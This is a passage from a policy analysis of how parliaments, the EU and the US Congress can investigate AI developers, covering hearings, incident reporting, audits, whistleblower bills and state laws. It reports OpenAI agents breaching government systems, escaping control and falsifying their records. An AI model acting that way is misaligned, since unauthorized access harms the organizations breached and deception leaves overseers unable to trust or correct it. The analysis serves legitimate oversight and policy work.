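Kwon began by apologizing, saying that OpenAI's response to the breach "was not good enough" and that it should have informed the people affected much sooner. The company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports a further explanation, that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact. When members asked why OpenAI hadn't gone directly to ministers, Kwon agreed that it should have.

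Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated." These answers suggest that a victim can fail to notice a fairly simple intrusion by an AI agent, so a government may depend on the developer to report it.

Kwon said OpenAI was now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. It had also begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm if a model used the internet in a way it wasn't supposed to. He gave some evidence that the company's habits had changed. The previous week, it had told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. He said OpenAI would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

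OpenAI has now told more than 100 organizations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, Information Age reports. This partly answers Casar's question, though the figure is for organizations, not incidents. OpenAI had also said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on AI models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for further cases. If the company needs that much computing power to search its own records, a committee is unlikely to be able to search them without help.

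Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified by video. He said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems, a claim the committee could not check without the transcripts. He also said the company would report any such breach within days.

News reports of the hearing describe public testimony but mention no private session with OpenAI. Australian committees can hear evidence in private, which would have made sense for details of how the agent got in.

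Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote in *The Guardian* the next day that it was "disappointing" that the committee hadn't asked Kwon harder questions. When Walsh testified two weeks later, the deputy chair, Senator Jonno Duniam, demanded to know why he hadn't supplied some (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). Duniam's complaint supports Walsh's point, since the committee could have asked Walsh for questions before Kwon appeared. An obvious one would have been who at OpenAI knew about the breach in August and who decided to wait.

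### What followed in Australia

The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October, six days after Kwon's testimony. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee also wanted companies to give Australian security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in the country. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the government was accused of vetting the letter and that one senator was worried about interference.

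On 10 November the government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and that a new safety regulator would enforce the rules. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review of the breach. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, relaying *The Guardian*, lists other duties the government will consider, such as maintaining security controls throughout a model's development and publishing a safety framework. The review also called for officials to consider a new criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable precautions and whose model then causes harm.

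The committee published its final report, with 46 recommendations, later in November. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee wants outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Companies that train models abroad might meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes.

Under mandatory reporting, a company may hesitate to report an incident if the report can be used against it. To address this, the committee also recommends barring regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorized activity. Regulators could still investigate the incident independently and penalize the company for what they found.

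The committee took three months from its creation to its final report, compared with ten months for the US House's AI task force. Its effect is harder to judge. The government said its November measures were aligned with the committee's early advice, but the government's own review also supported a similar approach. In August, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach, Webb and colleagues wrote that the government was already planning mandatory AI standards and legislation for early 2027. None of the 46 recommendations is law yet.

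One proposal is for a standing parliamentary committee on AI. The Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* includes a similar proposal from an earlier committee, for a joint committee created by statute to provide "continuous" oversight of the government's use of AI.

### The United Kingdom and the empty chair

The select committees of the House of Commons, which examine particular departments or subjects, can "send for persons, papers and records." But if someone refuses, a committee can only report them to the House, which has almost no usable penalties. The House last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned a non-member in 1880. In 2019 it reprimanded Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, for refusing to appear before its Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, and less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

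In 2022, the Commons' Committee of Privileges proposed making it a crime to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse. That would need an act of Parliament, and it still wouldn't reach a witness who stayed abroad.

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg declined repeated requests to testify before the UK House of Commons' Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee about Cambridge Analytica and disinformation. Facebook sent its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, in April. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, then warned that he would issue a formal summons the next time Zuckerberg entered the UK. In November, Collins brought together members of nine parliaments, including those of Canada, Brazil and Singapore, to question Facebook in London. Zuckerberg still didn't come, so they left an empty chair with his name in front of it and questioned a Facebook vice president.

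That same month, the committee obtained confidential Facebook documents from Ted Kramer, who ran Six4Three, a small American software company. Six4Three was suing Facebook in California, and Kramer had some of Facebook's internal files from the case. When he visited London on business, Parliament's serjeant at arms served him with an order to produce them. He hesitated because a California court had sealed them. After officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he risked a fine or prison, he handed them over, and the committee published about 250 pages.

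A British summons can get a nervous visitor to hand over files on a laptop, as it did with Kramer, even though nobody in living memory has been imprisoned for refusing one. A committee that wanted OpenAI's records could try the same approach with a customer, contractor or former employee in the UK, though a company aware of that case will probably be careful about which records people carry when they travel.

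British committees still struggle to get testimony from powerful people abroad. In November 2024, MPs planned to invite Elon Musk, who owns both X and the AI developer xAI, to discuss misinformation. He posted that the MPs would be summoned to the United States instead. X sent another executive to testify in February 2025.

Recent British inquiries into AI have dealt mainly with policy, not with what happened inside a particular company. A joint committee of the Commons and the Lords began an inquiry into human rights and AI regulation in July 2025 and was still hearing witnesses in February 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2026). In its September report, the committee called for a new law with stricter duties for riskier systems, and for an independent regulator that could impose penalties. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* quotes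 the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, as criticizing the government for waiting to see what happens. He was mainly trying to make ministers act, which is a select committee's usual job.

### The European Union

The European Parliament can set up a committee of inquiry, but the EU's treaties limit these committees to investigating alleged breaches or maladministration in applying EU law. The committees can ask EU institutions and national governments to provide documents and send officials. A private company can decline to take part, and the Parliament's main sanction is to withdraw the building passes of the company's lobbyists. It did this to Monsanto in 2017 and Amazon in 2024, after each company refused to attend hearings.

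Zuckerberg went to Brussels in May 2018 to meet the leaders of the European Parliament's political groups. The leaders had planned a private meeting but streamed it online after other members objected. The format suited him even better than the Senate's five-minute turns, because every leader asked questions before he answered any, and he could choose which ones to address in the time left.

The European Commission has much stronger powers under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It can require a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to provide documents and information. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It can evaluate a model if the answers don't establish whether the company has complied, or if it suspects that the model poses a serious risk across the EU. For an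 evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent its first requests that month.

The AI Act addresses two problems that the British committee could not overcome. Developers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it, so the Commission does not have to wait for an executive to enter its territory. The Act also allows substantial fines. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined €600 million for a misleading answer, while a house of the Australian Parliament could fine the same company at most A$25,000 for defying a summons.

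The act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it's less clear how far the Commission could investigate a model that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so members of the European Parliament won't automatically see what OpenAI or Anthropic tells it. Members can question the Commission's officials, much as Congress questions the Food and Drug Administration about a drug company's trials.

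### The New York City Council

On 5 October 2026, the day before Kwon testified in Sydney, the New York City Council held a hearing on the dangers of AI. Witnesses from AI companies and people who had recently left them testified, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

New York City's charter lets council committees require testimony under oath and demand books, papers and other evidence. If someone refuses, the council can ask a New York court to enforce the subpoena. In practice, this gives the council more power over a local company than a House of Commons committee has. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in the city, but a New York subpoena generally can't compel an executive in California to appear.

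The council has little say over how companies train frontier models, though it can set rules for how city agencies use AI. A hearing there is probably more useful to former employees than to the companies, because someone who has just left a developer can describe their concerns without waiting for Congress to invite them. Members of Congress can then follow up on anything specific.

### Why companies cooperated

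Legal power explains very little about who testified. Hanson-Young's committee and Briskey's had similar powers, and neither could compel a witness in California, yet OpenAI turned down one and sent a senior executive to the other within a week. Zuckerberg was free to refuse both the British and European parliaments, but he refused only the British one and met with the European Parliament.

Publicity better explains the timing of OpenAI's apology, which came less than two weeks after Albanese revealed the breach, while the story was dominating Australian headlines. But the Hugging Face attack was also front-page news in the United States, and OpenAI apparently sent no witness to Senator Hawley's hearing about it.

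The best explanation is probably what a company wants from the government, including access to its market. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Australian committee that copyright law needed to change to encourage them to train models there, and the government was already preparing binding rules for them. Similarly, Zuckerberg visited Brussels three days before the EU's strict new privacy law took effect. Companies have less of this incentive with an American committee as long as they doubt that Congress will pass an AI law. But OpenAI may have had other reasons for its choice in Australia. The Senate's invitation arrived late, and a committee run by the two largest parties may have looked more influential than one led by the Greens.

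Legislatures have found records harder to get than testimony. Because OpenAI wanted to train models in Australia, it apologized to the committee there and made some useful admissions, but there is no public sign that it handed over its logs or internal messages. The British committee got Facebook's files because it found someone who had them and was within reach of its officers. Congress has an advantage over these legislatures because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, executives and most of their records in the United States.

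## What could inform Congress better than hearings and subpoenas?

Congress could learn about trouble at an AI developer earlier from incident reports, independent audits, federal tests and whistleblowers than from a hearing. But under the main bill before the House, most of that information would go to the Commerce Department, and Congress would see little more than summaries and redacted copies. Only a separate whistleblower bill would bring information straight to Congress, by protecting employees who take their concerns to a member or a committee.

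Congress needs other sources of information because a committee can only ask about something it already suspects. For example, nobody in Congress knew to ask about the escape of OpenAI's agents in May. In September, ten House members from both parties, including Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, wrote to House leaders that Congress couldn't rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern," according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

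### Incident reports

The most detailed plan is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such a company would have to report a "critical safety incident" to a new under secretary of commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The sponsors' June draft would have allowed 15 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. A company that broke the rule could be fined up to $1 million a day.

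Reportable incidents under the bill include theft of model weights, "loss of control" of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so companies and the government would probably argue about it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the definition of a reportable incident under that law is still not settled.

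The 72-hour rule would have made little difference to the Hugging Face attack itself, because OpenAI announced its role the day after its security staff made the connection. It could have mattered more in May, because a report of what one of OpenAI's teams saw then would have reached the Commerce Department about six weeks before the attack. But OpenAI says the team didn't understand what it was seeing, so the company could argue that the 72 hours never began. The rule might also have sped up disclosure of the Medicare breach in Australia.

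The under secretary would have to review every company's report and, for the largest companies, could order an outside assessment. Members of the public could also report incidents, though the under secretary wouldn't have to review those reports.

Congress would get much less. Starting in January 2028, it would receive a yearly report of "anonymized and aggregated" information that leaves out trade secrets and anything that could harm security. Members might learn that the industry had 20 incidents in a year but not that 15 of them happened at one company. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the individual reports, so Ohio's attorney general could read a report that the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee hadn't seen.

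The bill requires prompt notice to Congress in one situation. If the commerce secretary ordered a company to suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, four committees would receive a copy of the order within three days. The list covers the two Judiciary committees, House Energy and Commerce, and Senate Commerce, but not House Oversight.

### Audits

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly outside audit of each company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own published safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

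The largest companies, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization." This verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, including those for models used only inside the company. At least every six months, it would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. It would also have to describe any important limits on what it was allowed to see.

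The bill accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard might be hard to apply, because two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model meets it.

Congress would see the public versions of both kinds of report. A company could redact trade secrets, details of its safeguards, and information that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it would have to justify the redactions. Federal and state attorneys general, but not congressional committees, could ask the under secretary to review redactions in a verifier's report. The bill exempts verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but that act gives no authority to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could still ask the Commerce Department for the full versions.

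The Government Accountability Office would report to two committees every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry. The reports could help Congress decide how far to trust the audits, but they wouldn't include the auditors' findings.

### Testing by a federal body

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under a mandate from the commerce secretary, already tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons if their developers agree. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, but submission is also voluntary, as Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

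The center can publish useful results. In late 2024, under its old name, it and its British counterpart reported on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2025 it published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But no statute requires it to give Congress its findings on American models.

The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have established the center in law and authorized $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029, FedScoop reported. Another bill would let the center ask companies how much of their AI research their models do without human review. Companies could still decline to take part in the center's evaluations, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

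In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stronger measure, which would make testing mandatory under a program at the Energy Department. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* states that the program's purposes include providing Congress with "the empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight." Few other AI safety bills treat Congress as a main audience for the results.

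Mandatory tests would still depend on the agency's resources. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, under one proposed framework for testing before release, a developer could release its model anyway if the center missed a deadline. Tests before public release would also have missed the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

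Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September showed how quickly an insider can get Congress's attention. Within about a week, Senator Ruben Gallego had asked for a select committee, ten House members had written to their leaders, and a coalition of advocacy groups had cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in a letter to senators published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Coxon wasn't the only cause, since the House members' and the coalition's letters also cited the summer's incidents.

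President Trump responded to the growing alarm by calling fears about AI a "hoax." A committee would have had trouble using Coxon's warning to prove him wrong, because Coxon apparently released no internal documents. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested, which suggests that he was sincere but doesn't show that he was right.

Members could have learned more by asking him which test result worried him, who had seen it and what those people had decided. With a date and a few names, members could then have asked Anthropic for the records. Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook were more useful as evidence because she brought the documents.

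The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make it safer to give Congress such details. Members of both parties introduced it in both chambers in May 2025. It would ban companies from retaliating against employees or contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger." Workers could report these to a regulator, a member of Congress, a committee or their own managers. Someone fired in retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The bill wouldn't protect a post on X, so it would give people like Coxon a reason to go to a committee first.

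The bill covers dangers as well as crimes, which matters because much of what might worry an AI researcher is legal. Current law protects someone who confidentially gives a government official a trade secret if they are reporting a suspected violation of law.

Companies can also discourage people from talking. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after reporters revealed it. Even with full legal protection, employees can describe only what they have seen, and a company can limit who sees its most sensitive work.

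The June draft included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act doesn't.

### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals is close to becoming law, and any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Incident reports, audits, emergency orders | In House committees since 23 July; no reported vote |
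| Trahan's revision of it | Wider incident reporting; disclosure and audits when AI helps build new models | Obernolte hadn't signed on |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, emergency powers | Outline released on 19 November; bill text to follow |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protection for staff who report dangers | Introduced in May 2025; no reported vote |
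| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Federal tracking of AI that does AI research | Announced in August 2026; no reported vote |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Mandatory federal testing | Introduced in September 2025; no reported vote |

Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are still asking experts for advice on the text of their SAFE AI Act. Their announcement, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "strong government oversight" but doesn't say whether Congress would receive the incident reports.

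The prospects for whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting to Congress itself may improve in January. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support them. Sponsors would need majorities that large to override a Trump veto.

### What the states already require

| State | Start | Main requirements |
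|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for some whistleblowers |
| New York | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports |
| Illinois | Audits begin in 2028 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, yearly independent audits |

California's law, SB 53, is already in force, but it might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Companies must tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, usually within 15 days. But loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report it under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers, since some of the agents falsified their records.

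In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to close gaps like this. They include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). He had also recently signed laws to set up a system of independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors.

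Congress could benefit from these state laws. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with the federal government, which presumably includes congressional committees, though the state wouldn't have to share them. California must also publish its first yearly summary of incidents in January 2027, but the summary will be anonymized, like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act could cut off this source. Its ban on certain state rules targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the June draft, which had a broader ban, the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. Trahan's revision would reportedly override only weaker state laws, and the SAFE AI Act would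 also let states go further than the federal rules.

### What the companies have promised

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. News reports mention no promise to show Congress what the auditors find.

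Earlier that month, Dario Amodei made a more ambitious promise, committing Anthropic to admit outside evaluators who would be embedded in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator might have noticed the escape in May as it happened, whereas the METR and Redwood researchers arrived after the July attack. But the coalition letter says such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." As long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company chooses the evaluators and can end their access.

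It's unclear how much either company has done. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation that would require evaluators with "employee-like access." According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he said Anthropic had already taken many of the steps he proposed and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Representative Greg Casar replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better. No embedded evaluator at either company appears to have published any findings.

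### Objections to the new rules

This reporting takes money and staff time, but for the developers that would need audits, the cost is likely to be small relative to their spending. The smallest of them would be spending about $330 million a year on AI, so even a $3 million audit would add about 1%. The burden on the government may be harder to manage. The Commerce Department would have six months to write rules for verifiers, and the fees in the FRONTIER Act would cover only the cost of registering companies.

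Letting more people into a company also gives spies more ways to steal its secrets, so the FRONTIER Act would let companies require auditors to work on site and forbid them to copy material or take notes. These precautions make sense for model weights, but they could ruin an audit of agent logs. Auditors would at least need good search software on the company's own computers.

The most serious objection is that auditors depend on their clients. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning as much from the company for consulting as for auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. To prevent similar conflicts, the FRONTIER Act would bar auditors and companies from having a financial interest in each other, and payment couldn't depend on the result of the yearly audit. The government could revoke a verifier's license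 if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe.

But the company would still choose its own licensed verifier, so a strict one might lose business. The bill would also make verifiers immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which would give them one less reason to be careful. The Commerce Department could assign verifiers itself, but the bill doesn't call for that.

Critics of regulation also worry that a law will lock in today's tests while the technology changes. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of licensed verifiers, replies that the FRONTIER Act doesn't prescribe a single method. Verifiers would compete to improve their tests, and one whose methods became obsolete could lose its license. That's a good answer about testing, but the bill does fix one technical threshold, the 10²⁶ operations that bring a company under its rules. The under secretary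 could raise that number but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law.

### What would still take a subpoena

If the FRONTIER Act were in force and a verifier reported that OpenAI had refused to show it the logs of one internal model, a committee could demand the full report, those logs, and any messages about the refusal. OpenAI would find it hard to call such a short list irrelevant or burdensome. It also couldn't say it no longer had the report, because the bill would require both the company and the verifier to keep an unredacted copy and the supporting material for at least five years.

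The verifier's report might not show why managers had refused or whether anyone had objected. That information would be in emails and interviews, and OpenAI would have no duty to volunteer it.

A committee might also need a subpoena when a company reported nothing. A year without incident reports could mean that the company's agents had behaved well, that nobody had noticed a problem, or that staff had decided an escape didn't count as "loss of control." The Commerce Department couldn't tell which, because it would receive no reports in any of these cases. To find out, a committee would need the company's internal alerts and the messages in which staff discussed whether to report them.
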